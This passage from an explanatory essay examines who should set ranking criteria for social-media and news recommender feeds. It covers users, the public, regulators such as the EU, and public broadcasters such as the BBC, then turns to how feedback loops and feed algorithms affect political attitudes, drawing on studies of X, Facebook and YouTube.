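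The models agree reasonably well with the average human reader, which is the usual standard of accuracy. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked GPT-4o against 4,562 posts, each labelled by at least four people. On the scale from 0 to 6, its scores were 0.95 points from the human average, while an individual's scores were typically 1.07 points from the average of the other labellers. In 81.2% of cases, Alexandria's model agreed with people about whether a value was present, though agreement fell to 68.8% for the hardest value.

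But if people's labels differ by a point or more, there may be no single correct label. A post praising a wife who obeys her husband may express caring to one reader and submission to another. A model that matches the average will tend to reflect the larger group's reading. Language models may also lean towards Western values, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge, and their participants all lived in the United States.

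Having a model label posts still gives it less power than having it choose them, as Pagan and colleagues did, because the user controls the weights. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest building separate labellers for groups of users who read posts differently. Users could then choose their labeller as well, but this would add another decision for people who may already find 19 sliders too many. The objection to labelling is much more serious for contested values such as tradition or equality than for spam, which nearly everyone can recognise.

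Somebody also has to decide which values belong on the list. Kolluri and colleagues imagine a "marketplace of values" to which communities could add their own. They ask whether a small committee should approve the additions or whether anything within a set of basic rules should be allowed. Either way, individual users would not control some of the choices.

### Private choices, public effects

A feed also differs from a bookshelf because one person's choice can affect others. Someone who asks for posts that mock a particular group may go on to repost them. If many people make the same choice, writers have a reason to produce more of that material. Kolluri and colleagues warn that selecting posts by users' values could create a filter bubble, in which people see only posts that fit their ideology. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts by readers' stated preferences, attacks on the readers'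 opponents hardly fell, which gives some support to this worry.

Laws that rely on user choice may not address such harms. UTS (2026) argued that the idea of a safe online environment in the September draft of the Australian bill was too narrow to cover risks to democracy or elections in practice, although those risks are central to the EU's Digital Services Act.

One reply is that company feeds also affect the public, and on a larger scale, because one change to the weights reaches everyone at once. When thousands of people and providers choose differently, no single mistake or owner can skew the whole public conversation. Societies also let people choose their newspapers and friends, even though those choices affect others. And most of the values popular in both arms of the Alexandria experiment were benign. People asked for more cheerful, useful and imaginative content and less spam. But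 they knew researchers were recording their choices, so this is only mildly reassuring.

Letting users choose the criteria works less well for adverts. A user might ask to see more engineering jobs, but her settings don't help other women who miss out on those adverts in the auction. Showing the adverts to a fairer mix of people also benefits some people who never changed the settings, such as a daughter who later hears about engineering from her mother.

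Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how much each user can change how often a value appears in their feed. Suppose 5% to 20% of the posts in most people's feeds feature tradition. A platform could let someone who dislikes tradition reduce its share to 5% but no lower, so that nobody could completely mute a competing value. This would keep most of the benefit of personal choice while guarding against the narrowest feeds. But users couldn't each choose their own limits, because the limits would have to apply even to people who reject them.

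## Letting the public set the criteria

On the fourth view, the public should set limits like these and other ranking criteria through elected governments, regulators, public broadcasters or citizens' assemblies. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that AI systems should embody principles widely endorsed by the people they affect, and a feed affects many people who never open it.

### Why a platform can't stay neutral

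Platforms usually can't avoid this dispute by favouring nothing, because systems that sort people or content usually create winners and losers, as Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2023) point out in *Mapping Value(s) in AI*. Suppose a user follows a news agency that posts 40 times a day and a friend who posts once. If the platform lists every post by time, it treats posts equally but gives the agency 40 times as many places as the friend. It could give both accounts equal space by showing one post from each, but that would hide 39 of the agency's posts, so no rule can treat both posts and authors equally here.

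The philosopher Seth Lazar takes this further in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*. He argues that theories of free speech, which are mostly about when powerful bodies should not interfere, are little use to a platform, because it builds the medium people speak through and so affects what they say whatever it does. He compares a platform to an authority that chooses a community's language and can revise it at any time, and so needs to know what purposes the language should serve.

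Lazar grants that a chronological feed has one advantage. Nobody at the company ranks posts by merit, so nobody claims to know better than the users what deserves their attention. But users have to do the filtering themselves, and the platform loses a way to limit abuse or to draw many people's attention to the same scandal. The platform still makes value judgments when it designs the reply button or writes its harassment rules.

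Rieder and colleagues add that some of a system's values emerge from how it interacts with its surroundings, so a public that sets the criteria would need to check the system's results as well as its stated goals.

### What makes power over attention legitimate

*Lecture I* (Lazar, 2024) distinguishes two ways of governing people. A law usually works from outside a relationship, and people can break it if they are willing to risk the penalty, whereas an intermediary works from inside the relationship, and a sender can't defy software that doesn't deliver a message. Matchmakers and editors have always had some of this power, but platforms have the reach of a social structure, such as a language, and one person can change them at will. That makes the power more worrying, but the public also knows whom to hold responsible, which is rarely true of a language or an economic system.

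Lazar is suspicious of such power because of three values. Individual liberty protects people from wrongful interference, relational equality means that they deal with one another as equals, and collective self-determination means that they jointly shape the terms on which they live. Power over other people threatens all three. He does not conclude that all algorithmic power should go, but he thinks anyone who governs through it has to pass three tests:

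- **What** the power is for: it must serve ends that its holder can justify to the people subject to it.
- **Who** holds it: they must have a right to decide.
- **How** they use it: they must follow known rules and answer for mistakes.

*Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* uses a thought experiment to show why good results aren't enough. It describes an advanced AI system that governs all public communication, protects everyone's rights and distributes attention fairly. People could still ask what gives this system the right to govern them.

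People disagree about what makes communication good. One response is Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that people who exercise political power over one another should justify it with reasons that others could accept whatever their religion or philosophy. For example, a regulator could defend a rule against posts giving a false election date, since voters of every party need the right date. But the truth of one church's teachings would not be an acceptable reason for promoting its posts.

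Lazar wants feeds to serve shared interests, such as gaining knowledge, being heard and organising with others. He puts particular weight on "civic robustness", the ability of people subject to power to find one another and hold the powerful to account. The political theorists Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung favour a norm that people should appeal to the common good in public debate, but Lazar objects that privileged people find this easier. He thinks people only need to tolerate and trust one another enough to accept a fair decision that goes against them.

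Attention is scarce, so a feed also has to distribute it fairly. Lazar borrows from Rawls's account of fair access to jobs, in which talent and effort may affect who succeeds but morally irrelevant traits may not. The author of a dull post isn't owed a large audience, but shouldn't lose readers because of race. Fairness also applies to readers, and those in disadvantaged groups should not get worse information because of their position. Fairness to speakers can conflict with fairness to readers, and Lazar doesn't always put speakers first.

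Lazar argues that users' agreement to a platform's rules when they join is not enough to justify its authority, because their consent can't justify harm to people who never joined, and someone who refuses to join mostly just loses access to everyone else. He also describes harms that no individual choice explains. In his example, a man is trapped in a tank, and each of a thousand people has a button with a one-in-a-thousand chance of flooding it. If they all press, the man has about a 63% chance of drowning, though each person was very unlikely to cause it. In a second version, each button adds one litre of water, and the man drowns once there are more than 700 litres. Lazar compares the platform to the tank because it turns a thousand mildly insulting likes into a serious harm. Punishing any one person would be excessive, but the platform can show such posts to fewer people.

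Consumer choice doesn't solve this problem, so Lazar doubts that middleware will help much. He calls democratic authorisation the "gold standard" of authority. He also wants platforms to publish their design choices and the alternatives, and to give outsiders the data they need to study system-wide effects. An individual appeal can correct a wrongly demoted post, but finding out whether a platform treats one group's complaints more strictly than another's requires an audit of many decisions.

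### Agreement without a shared morality

A public with a right to decide still needs a way to reach a decision. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles for AI, not to discover the true morality and program it into machines. Even someone who had discovered it couldn't convince everyone else, and would have to impose it on them. Gabriel considers three methods, all of which can apply to feeds.

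The first looks for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people accept for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred and others because they think rights promote welfare. A religious conservative and a secular liberal could likewise agree that a feed must not spread calls to attack a minority.

Such agreement tends to leave many choices unsettled. Gabriel notes that rights against harm have wide support but give little guidance on which goals to pursue, while rights to particular goods give more guidance but have less support. A ban on incitement, for example, doesn't determine how much weight a recommendation system should give a reply. Broad principles can also conceal disagreement. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility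 and privacy, but deep differences over what these words meant. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and regions such as Africa and South America had little part in them.

The second method is Rawls's veil of ignorance. People choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, so they can't favour themselves. Someone choosing rules for a feed from behind the veil might turn out to be a football fan, a journalist, or a teenager recovering from an eating disorder. The invented scores below show how satisfied 100 users are with two feeds, from 0 to 10.

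| | 95 users | 5 vulnerable users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping feed | 8 | 1 | 7.65 |
| Careful feed | 7 | 5 | 6.90 |

Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect themselves against the worst outcome, which here means choosing the careful feed. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would choose the highest average, which means the gripping feed. Gabriel tentatively suggests that they might favour the worst-off. The veil rules out some arguments, such as "this feed is fine because it suits people like me", but it can't determine how much enjoyment the majority should give up.

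### Majorities that go in a circle

Gabriel's third method is social choice, which combines people's views by a rule such as voting. One version would constantly add up everyone's preferences. He objects that preferences are often inconsistent and that adding them up ignores who gains and who loses. He is more hopeful about voting on broad principles after discussion. Voting treats people as equals, and it can make a decision binding on the losers, which a good argument alone can't do.

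But a vote may not produce a winner. Suppose three equal groups rank what a feed should favour most:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Accuracy | Diversity | Enjoyment |
| Group 2 | Diversity | Enjoyment | Accuracy |
| Group 3 | Enjoyment | Accuracy | Diversity |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer accuracy to diversity, so accuracy wins that vote two to one. Diversity beats enjoyment by the same margin, with the support of groups 1 and 2, and enjoyment beats accuracy with the support of groups 2 and 3. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever value the public adopts, two-thirds of people would prefer a different one.

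The order of voting then decides the outcome. If the public votes first on accuracy against diversity, accuracy wins and then loses to enjoyment. If it starts with diversity against enjoyment, the final winner is accuracy, and if it starts with enjoyment against accuracy, the final winner is diversity. The value that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help, because all three values get three points. The circle remains even if the groups differ in size, as long as no group is a majority by itself.

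A feed can mix values, but if each group wants more weight on the values it ranks higher, every possible mix would lose a vote to some other mix. Suppose enjoyment, diversity and accuracy each get a third of the weight. Two groups would vote to move some weight from enjoyment to diversity, a different pair would vote to move some from diversity to accuracy, and a third pair would vote to move some from accuracy to enjoyment.

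The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. When there are at least three options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet four mild conditions at once. The conditions are that the rule works for any set of rankings, follows unanimous preferences, ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two, and doesn't let one person always get their way.

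This does limited damage to the case for public choice. Under Arrow's theorem, no rule works for every set of rankings, but many sets cause no trouble. If Group 3 swapped its two lower choices, putting diversity ahead of accuracy, diversity would beat both rivals. Discussion can sometimes bring about such a change, for instance if enjoyment-seekers learn that a varied feed is also more fun. A company's board can end up in the same kind of cycle, and a chief executive avoids it only by acting as the dictator that Arrow's conditions exclude. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's view that people are unlikely to find a perfect method of combining their values. The cycle does refute the idea that a feed could simply carry out "the will of the majority", since there may be no such will until someone has set the agenda.

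### Which kind of democracy?

People who agree that news feeds should serve democracy may still want different feeds. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, shows how four theories of democracy lead to four kinds of recommender. The last column of the table applies them to an invented reader who mostly follows football and opposes a plan for new housing that her town council will vote on next month.

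| Model | Main values | What the reader might see |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Autonomy, privacy, dispersed power | Mostly football, an alert about the vote, and settings she can change |
| Participatory | Inclusion, active citizenship | Background on the plan, the main positions, and a rousing piece on why residents should get involved |
| Deliberative | Tolerance, open-mindedness | A calm case for the housing, because she opposes it, next to the case against |
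| Critical | Attention to marginalised voices | An angry first-person account by a homeless family |

In the liberal model, citizens need to know enough to vote and to hear about emergencies, but can otherwise read what they like. In the participatory model, more is expected of citizens, so the recommender pushes them towards things they ought to know. The deliberative model is based on the assumption that people form their views partly by meeting opposing ones. Personalisation can help, since software with data on a reader's views can find material that challenges them. Helberger only sketches the critical model, in which the recommender deliberately gives prominence to people who tend to be left out of polite debate.

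The models also differ on whether a given result is a fault. A feed that shows a reader only one subject may be making her an expert, which counts as a benefit under the liberal model. A feed in which members of a marginalised group mostly see one another's posts may give them the confidence to speak up, which fits the participatory and critical models. Under the deliberative model, both feeds look like filter bubbles. The models conflict over tone too, because a deliberative recommender would demote the emotional writing that gets people to a meeting.

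Helberger concludes that there is no gold standard for a democratic recommender. An order to "make feeds more democratic" would therefore leave the most important choice, what counts as democratic, to whoever carried it out.

Once someone has made that choice, software can put much of it into practice without giving everyone the same list. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, describe a way to move recommendations towards a chosen mix of topics:

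new weight = predicted chance of a click × (target share of topic ÷ current share of topic)

Suppose news gets 20% of recommendations across all readers and sport gets 80%, and the editors want 40% and 60%. The software doubles the weight of news and multiplies that of sport by 0.75, then rescales each reader's totals to 100%. If three-quarters of readers are football fans whose feeds were 10% news, and the rest had feeds that were 50% news, the fans now get about 23% news and the others about 73%. Their feeds still differ widely, and news rises to only about 35% overall, short of the 40% target. Kruse and colleagues acknowledge that their method only approximates the chosen mix.

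Researchers tested the formula on more than 13 million records from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. When the target was the mix of topics the paper's editors had chosen, the software got better at predicting which articles people clicked. When the target was an equal share for every topic, its predictions generally got worse. So pursuing public goals doesn't always reduce engagement, though the test used past clicks and can't show how readers would respond to the new lists over time. The formula works with any target, but it doesn't help people choose one.

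### Public-service recommenders

The most established way to give a recommender a public mandate is to have a public broadcaster run it. The BBC's charter requires it to act in the public interest and to "inform, educate and entertain" all audiences. Most of its UK funding comes from a household licence fee, so it doesn't need to hold people's attention for advertisers, and it can't concentrate on the audiences that are easiest to please.

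Three kinds of staff negotiate how the BBC's recommenders work. Data scientists propose a model, and product managers ask whether people will use it. Editors then choose difficult test material, such as stories about court cases or distressing events, and score the model's suggestions for it in an internal tool. The data scientists adjust the model or add rules, for instance to stop a light-hearted item from appearing beside a report of a death. The BBC releases a recommender only after it has met a quality threshold for a set number of weeks.

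A public mandate removes the commercial motive for chasing engagement, but it doesn't provide another metric. In 2023 the BBC still judged its deployed recommenders mainly by how often people clicked, and it had found no measure that captured its public purposes.

The BBC also has an easier task than a social network, because it makes or commissions everything it recommends. An editor has checked each programme before the software ranks it. TikTok and Facebook have to rank more material from strangers than any editorial team could check. Lazar raises the possibility of states funding independent social platforms on the BBC's model, but he notes that private companies tend to be better at making entertaining platforms, and that people join the ones others already use. He thinks a more promising approach is to change private platforms' incentives with large fines and a business model that doesn't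 depend on surveillance.

### Citizens' deliberation

Elections are a poor way to settle ranking criteria, since a party's policy on feeds is one of hundreds of things a voter weighs. In a citizens' assembly, a smaller group studies a single question. Organisers draw members by lot, often adjusting the draw so that age, sex and region match the population. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups and then vote on recommendations. For a feed, they might decide how much viewing time a platform should give up for more variety, and leave the engineers to work out the weights.

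Random selection can leave out small minorities. An unadjusted draw of 100 people has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Reserving two seats for the group guarantees its inclusion, but the other 98 members can easily outvote those two on every decision.

From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its governing documents, but treated the result as binding only if 30% of active users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included ending the votes. Facebook had around a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1%, and the company adopted the changes. Ten years later, as Meta, it brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to deliberate online about bullying in virtual reality, but it chose the subject and kept the final decision.

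Lazar calls this danger "participation theater," in which a company advertises its democratic intentions while it controls the agenda and decides what to do with the answers. He makes a similar criticism of Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews some of the company's content decisions. He thinks the board has arguably made some good judgments, but Meta defines its remit. He also worries that most people don't want to spend much time governing platforms. The Facebook vote supports this view, though people had little reason to bother with a vote that needed 300 million participants to count. An assembly needs only a few hundred willing members, but to have real authority it would also need a legislature or regulator to promise to act on its recommendations or explain publicly why not.

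### The EU's duties on systemic risk

The European Union has gone furthest in giving public authorities a say over feeds. Besides giving users the right to a feed without profiling, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess, at least once a year, how their design, including their recommenders, contributes to "systemic risks", the harms that a service can cause across society. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, minors, and people's physical and mental health. Platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and independent auditors check their work. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

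Suppose a company finds that teenagers who watch one dieting video soon see little else. The Act requires the company to deal with that risk but lets it choose how. It could limit how many videos on one topic appear in a row, give less weight to viewing time, or exclude some videos from recommendations altogether. The Act fits Lazar's preferred arrangement, in which elected governments set a broad mandate and stay well away from day-to-day decisions about posts.

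In November 2026 the Commission applied these rules to TikTok, formally accusing it in preliminary findings of breaching the Act with its "rabbit hole" algorithm. *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* (Holt, 2026) reports that the EU wants TikTok to change how its For You page works to help protect users' mental health. TikTok can answer the findings or offer commitments before the Commission reaches a final decision on whether to fine it.

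The case shows how a public authority can overrule a company's criteria without building its own feed. The stated objection is to the effect on users' health, not to the opinions in the videos. But the public's part was indirect. The elected European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the Act, and Commission officials then decided what it required of TikTok. Lazar calls the EU "really not very democratic".

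### Majorities, governments and experts

One objection to public control is that a majority could vote for a feed in which a small language or an unpopular religion hardly appears. Defenders usually reply that democracies protect some rights from ordinary votes, and Lazar's fair-opportunity rule would add a claim to some attention. Ranking by engagement also favours majorities, and it gives no one a right to complain.

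That reply works against open discrimination, but less well when the majority sincerely thinks it is preventing harm. In the 1950s, many Western publics would probably have classed posts by gay people as a danger to the young. Gabriel argues more generally that people accepted many past injustices at the time, so tying AI too closely to present morality would be a mistake. This is a good reason to make any public mandate expire unless legislators renew it, and to let several platforms interpret it differently.

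State influence on speech is a more serious danger. Lazar, among others, raises this concern, describing states as both the biggest threats to fair public communication and its main protectors. If democracies control feeds, authoritarian governments will find it easier to demand the same power. Even a well-meaning government has an interest in how a feed treats its critics. Companies also often adopt EU requirements worldwide to save money, so the rules affect people who had no vote on them.

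The best reply is to distinguish between the kinds of rules officials may set. A rule that platforms must test whether their feeds harm children's sleep gives a minister far less control over political argument than a rule that they must reduce "divisive" posts. By this standard, some of the EU's duties are safer than others, because researchers can at least try to measure harm to health, while harm to public debate is vague enough for a government to interpret in its own interests. Courts and independent regulators reduce this danger but don't remove it. Even the BBC, whose charter guarantees its independence, relies on the government to set its licence fee and choose its chair. In the United States, constitutional protection for some feeds would also limit what officials could require.

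The remaining worry is that experts will set the criteria in the public's name. Few citizens will read a risk assessment, so auditors, regulators and editors will make most of the decisions, and they may confuse their own tastes with the public good. In Helberger's participatory recommender, which nudges a reader of celebrity news towards politics, somebody has to decide what that reader ought to know. Defenders of public criteria can reply that experts already run feeds, and that those at private companies aren't accountable to voters.

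A better answer is to divide the work between researchers and the public. Researchers can estimate, for example, that a change in the weights would cut teenagers' late-night use by 10% and everyone's enjoyment by 2%, and the public can decide whether the trade is worth making. The two jobs can't be fully separated, because someone has to decide what counts as enjoyment before anyone can measure it. Lazar's standard for design choices suggests requiring platforms to publish the options they rejected and the estimated effects of each. An assembly or a parliament could then at least see which judgments the experts had made on its behalf and reverse them.

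## Do these systems copy existing differences or enlarge them?

A recommender keeps learning from how people respond to its own recommendations, so its outputs shape the data it later learns from. This is called a feedback loop. Even without the loop, a biased log or a badly chosen label can bring old inequalities into the first set of recommendations. The loop could then enlarge those inequalities, or turn a difference that began by chance into a lasting one.

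### How a lucky start can last

Suppose two videos, A and B, are equally appealing, and anyone shown either one has a 10% chance of clicking on it. A platform shows each video 1,000 times. By chance, A gets 110 clicks and B gets 90, so their measured click rates are 11% and 9%. Luck produces a gap at least this wide about one time in seven.

The platform then has 10,000 more showings to give out. The table compares the average results of three rules, assuming that A stays in the lead.

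| Rule | New showings (A / B) | Measured click rate (A / B) | Total clicks (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader gets every showing | 10,000 / 0 | 10.1% / 9.0% | 1,110 / 90 |
| Leader gets 90% | 9,000 / 1,000 | 10.1% / 9.5% | 1,010 / 190 |
| Showings follow past clicks | 5,500 / 4,500 | 10.2% / 9.8% | 660 / 540 |

Under the first rule, A's score starts too high but soon becomes accurate because the platform keeps showing A. B's score stays wrong at 9% because the platform never shows B again and so collects no data to correct it. A's score has only about a 1% chance of ever dropping below 9%. The measured gap in click rates has shrunk from 2 points to 1.1, but A has now had eleven times as many showings as B.

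The second rule reserves a tenth of the showings for the video that seems weaker, a practice engineers call exploration. B's measured rate recovers to 9.5% after 10,000 showings and to about 9.9% after 100,000. By then the two scores are so close that B will sometimes lead by chance and get the other 90% of showings. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, describes a family of algorithms known as multi-armed bandits, which break the loop by adding a controlled amount of randomness. The loss from exploration is small in this example. If B were worse, with a true rate of 9%, the 1,000 reserved showings would lose the platform about 10 of roughly 1,000 clicks.

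But exploration works here only because "leader" means the video with the higher click rate. If the platform ranks by total clicks, as a "most viewed" list does, the second rule increases A's lead from 20 clicks to 820, and to about 8,000 after 100,000 showings. B can't catch up while it gets fewer showings than A, because total clicks depend on past exposure as much as on appeal.

Under the third rule, A's lead also grows, from 20 clicks to 120, but its share of all clicks stays at 55%, so the rule copies the original accidental difference in proportion. A loop can therefore correct a difference, copy it or enlarge it, depending on what the platform counts and how heavily it favours whatever is ahead.

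The same can happen when A and B are groups of people, as in the earlier example of an apprenticeship advert that few women had seen. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends that systems explore more where they are least certain what a user wants, which would improve the predictions and spread exposure more fairly.

### Loops with simulated users

Real platforms are messier than two videos, and outsiders can rarely retrain one to see what happens. Researchers therefore began with simulations.

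*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes, adding ten new items at every step. Each user chose one item per step, never the same one twice. On average, users could judge 98% of an item's value to them in advance, but they strongly favoured items near the top of the list. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it looked more than six times as good.

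The researchers compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained at every step, and measured how much similar users' choices overlapped. After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, but the effect faded. With constant retraining, every method except random recommendation pushed the overlap above the level under ideal recommendations. The overlap kept rising without making users better off, and the users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. In a preliminary test, correcting the training data for which items the system had shown users reduced the overlap and increased the value to users.

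Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real film ratings, three-quarters of them from men. In each of 20 rounds, they trained an algorithm, let simulated users pick from its recommendations and added the picks to the data. With all three algorithms they tried, the average popularity of the recommended films rose.

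The paper also gives a short derivation:

new average popularity = old average + K × θ / (D + K)

Here D is the number of existing ratings, K is the number of new ratings, and θ is how much more popular the recommended films are than the average in the data. With a million existing ratings, 6,000 new ones and recommended films that have 500 more ratings than average, the average rises by about 3. The next round starts from that higher level. The average rises only while θ is positive, so the formula describes how an existing bias towards popular films spreads but doesn't prove that a recommender must have one.

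The loop also shifted women's recorded tastes further from their starting point than men's, and towards the average of a mostly male population. The recorded difference between men and women therefore shrank, while the recommendations concentrated on popular films. A platform that checked only for widening gaps between groups would have missed this shift, even though its recommendations would have suited women less and less.

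The simulation had much of this drift built in, because its users chose films only by their position in the list. A woman could not skip a highly ranked film because its subject didn't interest her. Real users can, and the system can learn from each skip. Mansoury and colleagues also stress that only the record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves.

The two simulations show that loops *can* enlarge differences under plausible rules, but not how strongly they do so on any real service. Ordinary testing on old data doesn't measure this either. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of the research, says that a static test can detect a bias already in the data but misses its growth over time. If responses to a system's own recommendations enter both the training data and the test data, the system is tested partly on behavior it influenced.

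### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The best field evidence concerns politics, where researchers have randomly assigned people to different feeds. In the summer of 2023, users of X could choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the pollster YouGov, asked which feed they already used, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two for about seven weeks. They worked without X's help and paid participants to stay on their assigned feed. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% of whom said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

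About three-quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, the default. The study therefore tested the effects of switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

| View at the end of the study | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
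| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Disliked Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the priority people gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points, and the share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points. Switching it off had no significant effect on either measure. Neither change had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other.

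The algorithm showed people a different mix of posts than the accounts they followed would have, and the differences fit these results. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts from each participant's chronological and algorithmic feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The algorithmic feeds also had more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, whose share fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

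The researchers suggest that switching the algorithm off had no effect because people kept following accounts they had found through it. If the algorithm shows someone a post by an unfamiliar conservative activist and they follow the activist, they will still see the activist's posts after returning to the chronological feed. People who had switched the algorithm on were 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who had stayed chronological. Their chronological feeds would also have contained about 60% more posts by such accounts. Switching the algorithm off didn't significantly change whom people followed.

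The table contains another hint that the effect lasts. On all three questions, people who switched the algorithm on ended up close to people who had been using it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm had already moved the long-term users before the study began. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to the same posts. They were somewhat older and more likely to have a degree. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such traits, but they say they couldn't rule out unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control.

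The results for switching on also come from only 1,206 people, and the true shifts could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to 9 or 10. With around 600 people in each group, a study has only slightly better than even odds of detecting a real rise from 20% to 25%. Studies of this size tend to overstate the effects they detect, so the 4.7 and 5.5 points may be too high. The evidence that there was some shift is stronger. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events also moved by 0.12 standard deviations, and chance would rarely produce a shift that large (p = 0.004). The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected.

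### Meta's 2020 election studies

Three years earlier, a larger project on Facebook and Instagram had found no such effects. Academics worked with Meta's researchers during the 2020 US election campaign. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) states that Meta could not block the results. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

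In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But their political knowledge, affective polarisation and issue polarisation did not change significantly.

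In Iyer's figures, posts from politically like-minded sources made up 53.7% of what people saw in Facebook's algorithmic feed and 48.1% in the chronological one. Posts from sources on the other side made up 20.7% and 18.7%, respectively. The algorithm showed people more from both sides and less from sources in between, but in either feed they saw about 2.6 posts from their own side for each one from the other. By this measure, the algorithm copied the imbalance in people's networks almost exactly.

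Another study in the project followed political news links through Facebook and found that conservatives and liberals had less overlap in the stories they saw than in those they could have seen, and even less in those they clicked on or reacted to. Iyer reports that the researchers attribute this to both the algorithm and the choices of users and their friends, so the study doesn't show how much the algorithm added.

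Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo chamber theory, which says that hearing mostly from one's own side makes people more extreme. For three months, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower for a randomly chosen part of a sample of 23,377 users. Such posts fell to 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Users also responded to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the reduction.

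Removing all reshared posts had no detectable effect on polarisation either, according to Iyer. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment in which removing political adverts for six weeks before the election also had no detectable effect on it. The advert result is less surprising given that parties had aimed most presidential adverts at their own supporters, often to raise money.

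### How much a null result rules out

"No significant effect" only means that any effect was too small for the study to detect. Cunningham (2023) argues that people have read far too much into Meta's results. He puts the margin of error for affective polarisation at about 0.03 standard deviations in the experiments on chronological feeds, reshares and like-minded sources. In the United States, affective polarisation grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over roughly 40 years, or 0.03 a year on average. Participants answered the questions after about six weeks with their new feeds. Even if feeds had caused all of the growth, six weeks' worth at the average rate would be about 0.003 standard deviations, a tenth of what the experiments could detect.

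The experiments also changed individual participants' feeds while leaving the feeds of people around them the same. A participant with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm. Milli and colleagues say such studies also can't measure how ranking affects what people write. If angry posts reach more people, some authors will learn to write angrily, and readers with chronological feeds will see those posts too. Cunningham roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than these experiments would measure.

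He doesn't conclude that social media caused most of the growth. Polarisation had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Many other countries have social media but no similar trend. These are good reasons to doubt a very large effect, but they come from history rather than Meta's experiments.

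### Bots that copy real viewers

Another worry is that recommendations lead people step by step towards extreme material. Observing what people watch on YouTube can't show whether this happens, because someone who watches increasingly extreme videos may be following the recommendations or may have sought them out.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts to separate the recommender's effect from viewers' own choices. The study took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same viewing history for all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed simple rules, such as always taking the first video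 in the sidebar or picking at random from the homepage. Any difference between the first bot and the others came from the person's own choices, because the other three took only what YouTube offered.

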